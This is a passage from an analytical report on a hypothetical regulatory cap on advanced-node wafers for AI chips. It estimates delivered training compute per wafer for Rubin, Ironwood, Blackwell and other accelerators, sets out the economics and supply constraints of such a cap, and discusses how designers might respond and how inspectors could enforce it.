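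A third party has tested Ironwood on inference. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran a model in FP8 on Ironwood and two Blackwell GPUs. When each user received 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip and the B200 8,903. The B200 in eight-GPU servers has a peak of 4.5 PFLOP/s in FP8, so Ironwood produced only about 3% more tokens per unit of peak compute. It trailed the GPUs at most other speeds. Google's engineers had helped tune the software, and inference depends more on memory bandwidth than training does.

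There is much less evidence on Trainium. Amazon was not among the 24 organizations in the June round of MLPerf. Until Amazon or a customer publishes a comparable result, we can only estimate Trainium's delivered compute by applying a general utilization figure to an uncertain peak. At 30–40% utilization, Trainium3's minimum peak of 48 PFLOP/s per wafer would mean 14–19 PFLOP/s delivered.

### Wafers for switches and CPUs

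Accelerators aren't the only chips in a training system that come from advanced-node wafers. NVIDIA's Blackwell rack has 72 GPUs, 36 of the company's own Grace CPUs, and 18 NVLink switch chips that connect every GPU to the others. Rubin GPUs have twice the link bandwidth, so the Rubin rack needs 36 switch chips if each one handles as much traffic as before.

Google's racks have no such switches. Each holds 64 Ironwoods in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and every TPU connects directly to six neighbours. The links inside the cube are copper. Links between cubes, and those that wrap around from one side of a cube to the other, go through optical circuit switches, 48 of which serve a full cluster of 9,216 chips. These switches pass light from one fibre to another without reading the data, so they don't need a large logic chip. Patel and colleagues count 8 or 16 host CPU trays per rack, depending on the cooling.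 With one or two CPUs per tray, that makes 8 to 32 CPUs per rack.

The table gives the estimated number of wafers each rack uses. NVIDIA and Google have not published the sizes of all the chips in the racks, so the estimates use an assumed size of 500 mm² and an assumed yield of 70% for every CPU and switch chip. The assumed size of each die is the reticle limit for Rubin and Blackwell and 550 mm² for Ironwood.

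| Wafers per rack | Blackwell | Rubin | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| CPUs | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.11–0.43 |
| Switch chips for direct accelerator traffic | 0.24 | 0.49 | none |
| CPUs and switches as a share of accelerator wafers | 19% | 26% | 5–22% |

Google doesn't use switch chips, which take 6% as many wafers as the accelerators in a Blackwell rack and 13% as many in a Rubin rack. The CPUs in a Blackwell rack take twice as much silicon as the switches. However, each Ironwood TPU needs 1.5 optical transceivers on average, and these contain small signal-processing chips that may also be made on advanced nodes.

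The network between racks adds little to the wafers a rack needs. Cisco's statement to MLCommons describes a 5 nm switch chip with a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports at the 400 Gb/s that each GPU in its clusters received. In a two-layer network where every GPU can use its full link speed, 128 GPUs need three of these chips. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore needs an average of 1.7, which adds under 1% to the wafers used for its accelerators. Each GPU also needs a network adapter. If each adapter were a 100 mm² chip made on the same kind of wafer, the 72 adapters would add about 3%.

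A cap on accelerator wafers alone would leave out all these chips. Counting every advanced wafer used in AI data centres would reduce compute per wafer slightly more for NVIDIA's racks than for Google's.

### Two pairs recalculated

Ironwood and Rubin, both made on 3 nm, are the clearest pair to compare within one node family. The MLPerf times give the ratio between the chips, but converting them to FLOP/s requires assuming a value for one chip. The next table assumes that the GB300 reaches the rule-of-thumb 30% of its FP8 peak and scales the other chips using their chip-minutes on DeepSeek-V3. A different assumption for the GB300 would change both columns by the same factor.

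| Step | Ironwood (2,048 chips) | Rubin (1,024 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PFLOP/s per chip, FP8 | 4.61 | 17.5 |
| Implied utilization | 26% | 17% |
| Delivered PFLOP/s per chip | 1.20 | 2.91 |
| Working packages per wafer | 24–41 | 19–21 |
| Delivered PFLOP/s per wafer | 29–49 | 55–60 |

Rubin's lead is smaller in delivered training compute, where Ironwood provides 0.49–0.88 times as much per wafer, than in peak compute, where it provides 0.31–0.56 times as much. Counting the CPUs and switch chips from the rack estimates raises the delivered range to 0.53–1.04, so the two would tie only if Ironwood's dies were at the small end of their range and its racks had few CPUs. Yields could matter more. If one chip's die yield were 50% and the other's 85%, the original 0.49–0.88 range would widen to 0.29–1.5. A 32% software gain for Rubin, like the GB300's, would cut the original range to 0.37–0.67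 unless Google improved its software too.

For 5 nm, the most useful test is the MLPerf round of November 2024, in which Google and NVIDIA both trained GPT-3. In the next round, in June 2025, Google entered Trillium only for image generation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who compared GPT-3 training times of 102 minutes on 512 Trilliums and about 193 minutes on 64 Blackwells. That makes a Blackwell 4.2 times as fast as a Trillium. Its peak compute is 4.9 to 5.4 times a Trillium's in FP8 and 2.5 to 2.7 times in BF16, depending on the version.

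A wafer yields at least 38 Trilliums and perhaps 72, against 19 or 20 Blackwells, so Trillium delivers 0.44 to 0.90 times as much training compute per wafer as Blackwell. The peak FP8 ratio is 0.34 to 0.77, so Blackwell leads on both measures. But Freund warned against dividing results by chip count, and the difference in cluster size is a good reason not to. Going from 64 chips to 512 takes three doublings, and if Trillium lost 10% of its efficiency at each one, the corrected range would be 0.6 to 1.2. A Trillium with a 500 mm² die could then overtake Blackwell.

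The gap between NVIDIA's own generations is also smaller in delivered compute than in peak compute. xpu.pub reported that Blackwell was about twice as fast per chip as Hopper in the 2025 test of training a large language model, compared with 2.5 times at peak. Since a wafer yields half as many Blackwells as H100s, a Blackwell wafer initially delivered 0.93 to 1.0 times as much training compute as an H100 wafer. Later software gains have probably moved Blackwell ahead.

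## Whether a cap would make designers care about wafer area

AI chip designers have little financial reason to save silicon today, because logic wafers are among the cheaper things they buy. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, three fifths of it on HBM.

| Component | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
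| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 60% |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 16% |
| Logic wafers | 3.1 | 7.0 | 13% |
| Circuit boards, power parts and other | 2.8 | 5.3 | 10% |

Logic's share of the cost has barely changed since early 2024, while memory's share has grown. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts logic's share at 10–16% if only the cost of logic is uncertain, and at 9–19% if the estimates of the other costs are off in the opposite direction from logic's.

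Wafers were also fairly easy to get. AI chips used about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, so their designers could outbid the makers of phone and PC chips, as Epoch AI points out. They could not do that with HBM or CoWoS, because hardly anyone else buys them.

### Silicon in the price of a chip

A 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500 and yields about 40 working H100s, so the silicon in each one costs about $430. An H100 sells for around $25,000. If NVIDIA could get twice the compute from every wafer, it would save about $215 per H100-equivalent, less than 1% of the price.

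The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, using selling prices and power ratings from Epoch AI and the usual 70% die yield. It assumes that the B300 and Trillium dies are at the reticle limit and that Ironwood's are 550 mm². For the MI355X, it counts only the compute dies.

| Chip | Wafer cost per chip | Share of selling price | HBM per wafer, TB | Chip power per wafer, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
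| H100 | $430 | 1.7% | 3.3 | 28 |
| B300 | $920 | 2.1% | 5.5 | 27 |
| MI355X | $430 | 1.5% | 13.5 | 66 |
| Trillium | $460 | 11% | 1.2 | 14 |
| Ironwood | $620 | 5% | 6.2 | 31 |

Silicon makes up a larger share of a TPU's price than of a GPU's because Google pays a much smaller markup over production cost than GPU buyers do. Google therefore has somewhat more reason than NVIDIA to save wafers, but even for Trillium, doubling compute per wafer would save only about 6% of the price.

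### What one more wafer would be worth

Under a binding cap, a designer can't buy another wafer at $17,500, so that price no longer measures what a wafer is worth. The better measure is the shadow price, the amount a designer would gain from one more wafer:

shadow price ≈ good packages per wafer × gross profit per chip + wafer price

The wafer price goes back in because gross profit has already deducted it.

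Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts NVIDIA's gross margin at 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. At that margin, an H100 earns about $18,700 in gross profit, and a wafer of H100s is worth about $780,000, or 44 times what TSMC charges for the wafer. A wafer of B300s is worth about $630,000.

Subtracting component costs from the price, instead of using the margin, gives a second estimate of the H100 figure, about $890,000 per wafer. This uses Epoch AI's estimate of $3,480 for the components of an H200, which has the same die with more memory. The margin method gives a lower result partly because it also deducts costs such as assembly and testing. Die yields from 50% to 85% would move the margin method's result from $560,000 to $940,000.

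At $780,000 per wafer, the silicon in one H100 effectively costs $19,100. Doubling compute per wafer would then be worth about $9,600 per H100-equivalent instead of $215. On these numbers, a binding cap would make saving silicon roughly 45 times as valuable.

That figure is rough and could be too high or too low. NVIDIA's margin also reflects its software and its position as market leader, and some of the margin would go to memory makers if memory were scarce too. Selling more chips also normally lowers their price, though perhaps not for a few extra wafers. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand for NVIDIA's products next year. But a tight cap would raise chip prices. If it halved supply and the H100's price doubled, one more wafer would be worth about $1.8 million.

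Google buys TPUs to use them, so the price of the GPUs it would otherwise buy is a better starting point than the margin on a TPU. One Ironwood has 2.3 H100-equivalents of peak compute, which would cost about $34,000 in B200s. If Google found the two kinds of compute equally useful, a wafer of Ironwoods would be worth close to $1 million to it.

These estimates depend on how many chips a wafer yields, and one industry forecast implies far fewer than assumed here. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that using a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 for AI chips instead would produce about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more Ironwoods. That is 6 Rubins or 14 Ironwoods per wafer, compared with the 19 and 32 calculated earlier. The CPUs and switch chips that go with each Rubin account for some of the gap. The rest could come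 from lower yields or from wafers finished too late to become chips that year.

Even with a third as many chips per wafer, a B300 wafer would be worth over $200,000. The forecast can also be used to check the comparison between the two chips. The extra Ironwoods would have about 56% of the peak FP8 compute of the extra Rubins, which is the top of the 31–56% range calculated from die areas, although the forecast's round numbers leave a wide margin of error.

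### Whether designers would feel the scarcity

TSMC might collect much of a wafer's scarcity value by raising prices. It already earns a gross margin of 66% (张, *台积电法说会*). *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company asserted its bargaining power more openly on its October earnings call. A government that auctioned wafer permits would collect the value instead, but designers would pay it either way.

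Even if regulators gave permits away, designers would gain from saving silicon, because they could use the wafers they saved to make more chips. That incentive would weaken if regulators based each designer's quota on how many wafers it used the year before, because using fewer wafers would then reduce its next quota.

### When memory, packaging or power runs out first

An extra wafer is useless without memory to put beside its dies, so a cap limits production only if it is below the number of wafers that the available memory and other inputs can support.

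A cap of 500,000 wafers, or 13% of supply, would have had no effect in 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 380,000 logic wafers that year, along with roughly 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. If they had bought all the remaining HBM and kept the same mix of chips, they could have used about 420,000 wafers. The remaining packaging would have allowed about 440,000. The actual limit was probably below 420,000, because other chipmakers needed some of that HBM.

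Designs with more compute per wafer also tend to need more of the other inputs. A wafer of MI355X compute dies needs 13.5 TB of HBM, about 2.5 times as much as a wafer of B300s. If a cap led buyers to switch to such chips, memory could become the limit again before they had used up their wafers.

Power sets another limit. The chips from every 100,000 H100, B300 or Ironwood wafers draw about 3 gigawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the data centre. TSMC considers this limit when it plans new capacity. It said in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for power, data-centre construction and its customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

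The scarcest input was harder to identify in 2026 than in 2025. In March, Chiam and colleagues named 3 nm wafers as the main bottleneck, and said the packaging shortage was easing and memory was likely to be the next bottleneck. They expected AI chips, together with the CPUs and network chips around them, to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They wrote that TSMC could not add enough capacity to meet demand for two years because it lacked cleanroom space. According to 张, an extra 3 nm fab that TSMC has since announced will not start volume production until the first half of 2028.

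Memory makers say the shortage could last longer. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030 and has already signed contracts for more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* quotes Micron's chief executive, who expects supply to be "much tighter" in those two years than in 2026. Chiam and colleagues write that profits on ordinary memory have caught up with those on HBM, so memory makers would want higher prices before switching more production to HBM.

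Companies that sell chips or memory gain from talk of shortages, so buyers' actions are better evidence than sellers' statements. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory deals. This suggests that NVIDIA expects memory to be at least as hard to get as wafers. But IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, still listed wafers among the critical components in short supply, along with substrates and advanced packaging.

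A cap set slightly below current wafer use would probably limit production at first, since wafers are already scarce. Whether it still did in 2027 or 2028 would depend on HBM supply, so a regulator would need to forecast that supply before setting the cap. Buyers might also want fewer chips than a cap allowed, for example under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban large training runs as well as cap production.

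When wafers ran short in 2026, companies first looked for more. AI buyers took capacity from phone makers, and Chiam and colleagues expected some customers to turn to Samsung or Intel. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers to expand substrate, packaging and testing capacity through 2028. A legal cap that covered every fab would keep companies from finding more wafers, so designers would have to get more from the ones they had.

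### Precedent: NVIDIA's chips for China

US export rules limit measured properties of a chip rather than the number of wafers, and NVIDIA has adapted to them quickly. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips, so NVIDIA slowed the links and kept the processing power the same. It sold about 28,000 of the resulting A800s before the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's sales table. The H800 followed in early 2023.

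In October 2023, the US government dropped the link test and limited total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead. NVIDIA responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370 TPP, just under the 2,400 threshold for one category of controls. Its density of 2.9 was also just below the 3.2 threshold for chips with lower TPP. The rule did not limit memory, and NVIDIA gave the H20 96 GB, compared with the H100's 80 GB. In April 2025, the government closed that gap too by requiring a licence for the H20.

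The H20 used silicon wastefully. NVIDIA sold about 1.5 million of them, with the combined compute of only about 220,000 H100s. Their dies would have filled about 37,000 wafers, enough to make 1.5 million H100s. The true waste was smaller, because the H20 could use dies with too many faults for an H100. NVIDIA also wrote down $1.9 billion of unsold H20s after the April rule, which Epoch AI estimates at 600,000–700,000 chips.

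This precedent fits a wafer cap only partly. It shows that a designer will keep its chips just within a legal limit and improve whatever the rule doesn't limit. Under a wafer cap, it would spend more on memory, packaging and power for each wafer, and move circuits onto silicon that the cap doesn't count. But NVIDIA could respond within months because it only had to disable parts of an existing die, whereas getting more compute from a wafer usually takes a new die. The rules also changed after one year and again 18 months later, and a designer that expected a wafer cap to change as often would hesitate to design a chip around it.

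### Precedent: Japanese cars in the 1980s

A closer match is the limit Japan placed on its car exports to the United States in April 1981, under pressure from Washington. It allowed 1.68 million cars a year and did not restrict the kind of car.

A limit on the number of units acts like a fixed charge on each one. If scarcity adds $1,000 to the price of every car, a $5,000 model costs $6,000 and a $10,000 model costs $11,000, so the better car costs 1.8 times as much as the cheaper one instead of twice as much. Some buyers will trade up, and manufacturers earn more by filling the quota with better-equipped cars.

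The economist Robert Feenstra measured this effect in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980–81* (1984). He estimated what buyers paid for features such as size and horsepower, then separated price increases for the same car from those due to better cars. He attributed about two thirds of the first year's rise in import prices to better cars. Japanese manufacturers later launched luxury brands in America, beginning with Honda's Acura in 1986, but by then cheaper petrol and higher incomes would have favoured larger cars anyway.

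Wafers resemble the cars in the most important way, because a permit would cost the same whatever a designer put on the wafer. Car makers under the quota raised quality quickly by changing their product mix, and chip designers can do the same. Google's shipments moved to newer TPUs fast enough in 2026 to make the average chip a fifth more powerful in three months. In its first quarter of production shipments, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. A wafer of Rubins has at least 3 times the peak FP8 compute of a wafer of Blackwells.

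The comparison is weaker over longer periods. Car makers could add equipment that buyers already wanted and engineers knew how to build, but chip designers are already near the limit of what they can fit on a die. Once every wafer went to the densest existing chip, further gains would have to come from new designs.

### Why the shift could be small

Developing a new chip takes about 18 months, according to *Defying Moore*, and production has to grow after that. So for about the first two years, a cap announced at short notice would mostly change which existing chips get made.

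Software would also slow any move from GPUs to custom chips, because most developers outside Google and Amazon have written and tuned their code for NVIDIA's hardware. If the cost of switching led a buyer to value a TPU's compute at 70% of an equal amount on a GPU, a TPU wafer would need over 40% more compute than a GPU wafer to be worth as much to that buyer. At present, a 3 nm wafer of Ironwood TPUs has 0.31–0.56 times the peak FP8 compute of a 3 nm wafer of Rubin GPUs. The ratio based on MLPerf training times is higher, at 0.49–0.88, because Rubin used a smaller share of its peak. If designers could trade permits, a cap today would be more likely to move wafers towards Rubin than towards Ironwood.

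The strongest reason to expect a cap to have only a modest effect seems to be that competition already rewards density. The $215 saving from doubling compute per wafer counts only the silicon. A designer that doubled a die's speed without making it larger would also let customers do twice the work with the same package, server and perhaps memory, which is worth thousands of dollars per chip. NVIDIA made the jump in density from Blackwell to Rubin without any cap.

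A cap would mainly change decisions in which designers use extra silicon to save something else. For example, using 25% more silicon so that a chip can run at a lower clock and draw less power costs about $110 per H100 today. At the shadow price estimated above, it would cost about $4,800, which would give designers a strong reason to choose the faster clock if they could get the power.

But they would not necessarily choose more training compute. Under a cap, designers would want to earn as much as possible from each wafer, and much of that income now comes from running finished models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Memory and links between chips matter more for that work than peak speed does. A designer with a fixed number of wafers might therefore make a chip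 like the TPU 8i, which has extra on-chip memory for inference, instead of the densest training chip it could build.

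## How more training compute could be drawn from capped wafers

Designers and buyers could respond to a wafer cap in several ways, some within weeks and others only after about two years. The gains are easier to compare as months of ordinary growth in AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A response that multiplies training compute by g is then worth:

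months = 12 × ln g ÷ ln 2.5

Doubling the compute equals 9 months of growth, and a 10% gain equals 1.2 months. Epoch AI sees signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If growth did slow, each gain would equal more months. Using an older Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, would make each of these times about a quarter shorter.

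### A cap of 100,000 N3 wafers

If regulators allowed AI accelerators 100,000 N3 wafers a year and forbade compute dies on any other node at 5 nm or more advanced, the cut would be severe. Forecasts by Chiam and colleagues imply that AI would take at least 600,000 N3 wafers in 2026, including those for CPUs and network chips.

Nobody publishes the mix of accelerators on N3, so the mix below is partly a guess. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's roughly 800,000 TPUs would have needed about 25,000 wafers if all were Ironwoods. NVIDIA's nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue in the quarter to October implies about 21,000 wafers, assuming $50,000 per GPU. The mix therefore gives the two companies equal shares and splits the rest between AMD and Amazon.

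| Chip | Share of wafers | Working chips per wafer | Delivered PFLOP/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 40% | 19 | 55 |
| Ironwood | 40% | 32 | 39 |
| MI355X | 10% | 47 | 62 |
| Trainium3 | 10% | 32 | 21 |
| Whole mix | 100% | | 46 |

The delivered figures for Rubin and Ironwood come from the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark and assume, as before, that Blackwell trains at 30% of its FP8 peak. The MI355X and Trainium3 have no comparable result, so their figures use Ironwood's 26% utilization. The Trainium3 figure also assumes that its dies are the same size as Ironwood's, 550 mm² each.

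A year's production would have a peak performance of about 11 million H100-equivalents and deliver 4.6 million PFLOP/s. If all those chips could work on one job, they could perform the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 11 minutes.

### Running chips at higher power

Operators' quickest response to a wafer cap is to raise the power limit on existing chips so that they hold a higher clock speed, if the cooling and power supply allow it. NVIDIA already sells the same Blackwell dies at two power levels, and the higher-power version has 11% more peak compute.

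A chip that runs 10% faster uses about a third more power if its voltage rises with the clock. The extra speed would add at most 1.2 months of growth, because memory and links do not speed up with the clock. If the scenario's chips normally draw 3 gigawatts, as 100,000 wafers of Ironwoods would, running them 10% faster would require about one more gigawatt.

Heat also shortens a chip's life, and a cap would make worn-out chips hard to replace. If running a chip 10% faster heated it enough to cut its working life from five years to four, it would do 12% less work in total. Operators might accept that loss to finish one important training run early, but it would be a poor use of a fixed supply of wafers.

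Both GPUs and custom chips could gain. Google may have more room to raise its clocks, since it sets them more cautiously than NVIDIA does.

### Giving the wafers to the best existing chip

Buyers could also order more of whichever chip delivers the most compute per wafer. The fab would first have to make the wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that the chips would arrive about ten weeks after that.

Rubin is the best choice that benchmark results support. If all 100,000 wafers became Rubins, they would deliver 5.5 million PFLOP/s, 20% more than the mix, which equals 2.4 months of growth. The gain in peak FP8 speed would be 48%, or 5.1 months, but Rubin uses a smaller share of its peak than Ironwood does.

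The gain depends on Ironwood's die area, which is uncertain. It would be 1.3 months if the dies are 450 mm² and 3.6 months if they are 700 mm². Chiam and colleagues' forecast of what reallocated phone wafers would yield suggests a gain near the low end, since it puts Rubin only about 13% ahead in delivered compute.

Two other chips might beat Rubin. At Ironwood's utilization, an MI355X wafer would deliver about 62 PFLOP/s, and so would a TPU 8t wafer if each chip has one compute die of the maximum size, made by TSMC on N3. Either would raise the gain to 3.8 months. No published training result confirms either chip's utilization, and a chip with modestly lower utilization than Ironwood's would fall behind Rubin.

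Memory supply would not limit chip production at this level of cap. A year's production of MI355Xs would need about 1.35 million TB of HBM, around 60% of what the market supplied in 2025, assuming an average price of $15 per gigabyte. Rubins made from the same wafers would need less than half as much.

On present evidence, this response to a cap favours GPUs. If a custom chip did provide more compute per wafer, its software could delay the switch. SemiAnalysis reported that Amazon planned no support before mid-2026 for the Trainium software mode that most researchers prefer.

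### Moving from inference to training

The largest quick gain could come from shifting chips from running models to training them. Suppose 40% of the scenario's compute trains models and the rest runs them (the 40% is an invented figure). Raising the training share to 55% would increase training compute by 38%, worth 4.2 months. Using every chip for training would increase it 2.5-fold, worth a full year.

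Most of the extra training compute could come from reassigning chips, without moving any wafers. Rubin, Ironwood and the MI355X can all do both training and inference, so their owners could switch them to training within days, provided the chips sit in clusters with fast enough links. Only chips designed for inference, such as the TPU 8i, would require new wafer orders. If the 8i and the 8t both have dies of the maximum size, moving a wafer from the 8i to the 8t would raise the wafer's peak compute about 2.5-fold.

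Training could displace many other uses of AI compute. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute, which also serves image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the global stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the stock would rise by a third each year even without a cap.

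Companies earn revenue from running models, so they would move chips from that work to training only if they expected a better model to earn more than they gave up, or if a government paid for or ordered the training. The shift would increase training compute on both GPUs and custom chips.

### A training-only design

A new chip would bring no gain for about two years. Designers could save some area without giving up anything that training needs, for example by dropping 64-bit arithmetic. ServeTheHome reports that Google used AI models to shrink parts of the TPU 8t and 8i, which left room for more cores.

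NVIDIA's Rubin CPX, an inference chip, suggests how much arithmetic a designer could add by removing other functions. According to SemiAnalysis, the CPX reaches 20 PFLOP/s in dense FP4 with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The standard Rubin was then rated at 33.3 PFLOP/s and 20.5 TB/s, or about 16.7 PFLOP/s and 10 TB/s for each of its two dies. If the CPX has a single die of the same size, NVIDIA got 20% more arithmetic while cutting memory bandwidth to a fifth.

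That is a poor trade for training because many of the extra multipliers would sit idle until data arrived. Rubin already reaches only 17% of its FP8 peak on the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. A designer might do better to keep Rubin's arithmetic capacity and use the saved area for memory interfaces, links and on-chip memory.

Two hypothetical chips, each with two N3 dies of the maximum size like Rubin, show the difference. The first has Rubin's utilization and 20% more arithmetic, which is generous given the example of the CPX. It would deliver 66 PFLOP/s per wafer, 4.8 months of growth ahead of the mix. The second has Rubin's peak speed and Ironwood's 26% utilization, and would deliver 87 PFLOP/s per wafer, 8.3 months ahead.

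Some of that second gain may come from software. If Rubin's software improved as much as the GB300's did, the gain would be worth 3.6 months without using more wafers.

Google is well placed to build such a chip because it already designs separate chips for training and inference, and the CPX shows that NVIDIA could do the same.

### Moving circuits to dies the cap does not count

If the cap covered only compute dies, designers could move cache, links and control circuits to dies made on older nodes. Cache is the best candidate because it gains little from N3.

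Moving the circuits that fill a sixth of a die elsewhere would leave room for 20% more of everything that stays, which is worth 2.4 months. A gain of that size is plausible, given that the MI300X is 22% faster than the H100 per square millimetre of compute die. Rubin and Ironwood already have some links on separate dies, so their designers have less left to move.

AMD has the most experience with this approach and would benefit first. NVIDIA and Google could adopt it in their next designs, but this would add bonding steps and create more ways for a package to fail.

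### The scenario's results

The table shows what a year's 100,000 wafers would deliver under each response. It leaves out shifting compute from inference to training, which would increase the training compute in any row.

| Use of the wafers | Delivered, million PFLOP/s | Months of growth | Earliest effect | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mix | 4.6 | 0 | | |
| Typical mix, clocks 10% higher | up to 5.0 | up to 1.2 | weeks | both |
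| All Rubin | 5.5 | 2.4 | months | GPUs |
| Training-only chip with 20% more arithmetic than Rubin | 6.6 | 4.8 | about two years | both |
| Training-only chip with Rubin's peak and 26% utilization | 8.7 | 8.3 | about two years | both |
| The same chip with a sixth of the die moved elsewhere | 10.4 | 10.7 | about two years | both |

Even the gain in the last row would make up for less than half of the production the cap would prevent in the meantime, because two years of ordinary growth would multiply uncapped production by about 6.

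Some of that ordinary growth would continue under a cap, because new chip generations improve even when wafers are scarce. But better chips have provided only a small share of growth. Between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the rise in NVIDIA's average compute per wafer accounted for about 4 of the 18 months of growth, and most of the rest came from using more wafers. Rubin's larger jump in peak speed would raise that share, but by less when measured in delivered compute.

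### How the counting rule changes the ranking

The scenario includes only compute dies. The next table gives the delivered compute, in million PFLOP/s, from 100,000 wafers if all of them went to one type of chip and its supporting silicon. It assumes that 70% of the main dies work, and it uses the earlier guesses of 100 mm² for each of Rubin's and Ironwood's separate link dies.

| Silicon counted | Rubin | Ironwood | MI355X |
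|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies only | 5.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| All logic dies in the package, 16 nm and newer | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.8–2.9 |
| Compute dies, CPUs and switch chips | 4.4 | 3.2–3.7 | not estimated |

The MI355X falls from first to last in compute per wafer when its 6 nm I/O dies are counted, while Rubin and Ironwood barely change. Including CPUs and switch chips slightly narrows the gap between Ironwood and Rubin. Regulators' choice of which chips and dies to count would therefore favor some designers over others.

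**Compute dies only.** An inspector would need to know which design is on each wafer, how large its dies are and how many go into a package, all of which the fab has in its records. Laboratories can check later by opening up chips that buyers have received. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) examined a die taken from a Supermicro server.

Deciding what counts as a compute die is harder. The engine on the TPU 8i's I/O die already does a form of arithmetic, and a designer could move more work onto that die and still call it an I/O die. Signs of this would be the same customer ordering more older-node wafers, and I/O dies that get larger or use more power from one generation to the next.

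A cap on all advanced-node wafers closes that gap, but regulators have to choose carefully which nodes it covers. If the scenario had capped only N3, NVIDIA could have gone back to making Blackwells on 5 nm. About 194,000 wafers of Blackwells would deliver as much compute as 100,000 wafers of Rubins, and Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 2.4 million 5 nm wafers in 2025, so NVIDIA would need only 8% of that output.

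A cap on N3 alone would count the lower dies of AMD's MI455X but miss the N2 dies that do the main arithmetic.

An inspector would need each customer's orders for every covered node. Counting wafers at the N3 fabs would not be enough, because TSMC is moving some steps of N3 production to other fabs to free capacity, according to Chiam and colleagues. The clearest sign of a shift would be a customer's N3 orders falling while its orders on another node rise.

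**CPUs and switch chips** now compete with accelerators for the same wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, NVIDIA makes its Vera CPU and NVLink 6 switch on N3, and Rubin's faster network also uses 3 nm signal-processing chips for optical links. ServeTheHome reports that Google pairs every two TPU 8i chips with one of its own Axion CPUs. A Rubin rack has the same ratio of accelerators to CPUs.

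The inspector would have to find out where each chip ends up, because ordinary data centres also buy CPUs and switch chips. Existing public data would help little. Epoch AI's wafer count covers accelerators from four designers and leaves out host CPUs, network chips and smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft. Regulators would also have to classify products that don't fit existing categories. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes seven kinds of chip, three of them for computing, that work as one system.

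If a rule exempted CPUs and switches, a designer could move work from the accelerator to those chips. An inspector could check for this by tracking the number of CPUs and switches per accelerator, since a sudden rise would need an explanation.

Counting wafers at the fab captures every layer of a stacked chip, but measuring the finished package does not. The MI355X has 880 mm² of compute dies on top of I/O dies that are at least as large, so its footprint accounts for about half of its logic silicon or less. A photograph from above shows only the top layer, so an inspector would need a list of every layer with its size and process node. More orders for bonding equipment and higher power use for the same footprint would suggest a designer was stacking more silicon.

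Wafer-scale chips are the easiest to count, since each wafer yields one chip, but inspectors could miss them altogether. Those who identified AI chips by their HBM, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly suggests, would overlook Cerebras's processor and Amazon's Trainium3SR.

A wafer-scale chip with Rubin's compute density would reach about 470 PFLOP/s in FP8, 40% more than a wafer of Rubins. But it couldn't have HBM beside the dies, and on-chip memory would probably cancel much of that gain, as it does on the WSE-3. Signs of such a chip would be whole wafers leaving the fab uncut and orders for logic wafers without matching orders for HBM.

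### Signs of a shift across all the rules

A shift would appear first in wafer orders by customer, because designers place them months before the chips exist. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in early August 2025 about "massive upward revisions" to TPU orders for 2026, well before the market noticed. It sells such forecasts, so it has an interest in the claim. It also projects that Apple's share of the newest node will fall from nearly 100% at N3 to under 50% at N2 as AI chips take more.

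Outside estimates of wafer output are too rough to use for enforcing a cap. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's 2025 N3 output at about 1,185,000 wafers, and Epoch AI puts it at about 1,278,000. The 93,000-wafer difference is nearly the scenario's whole allowance.

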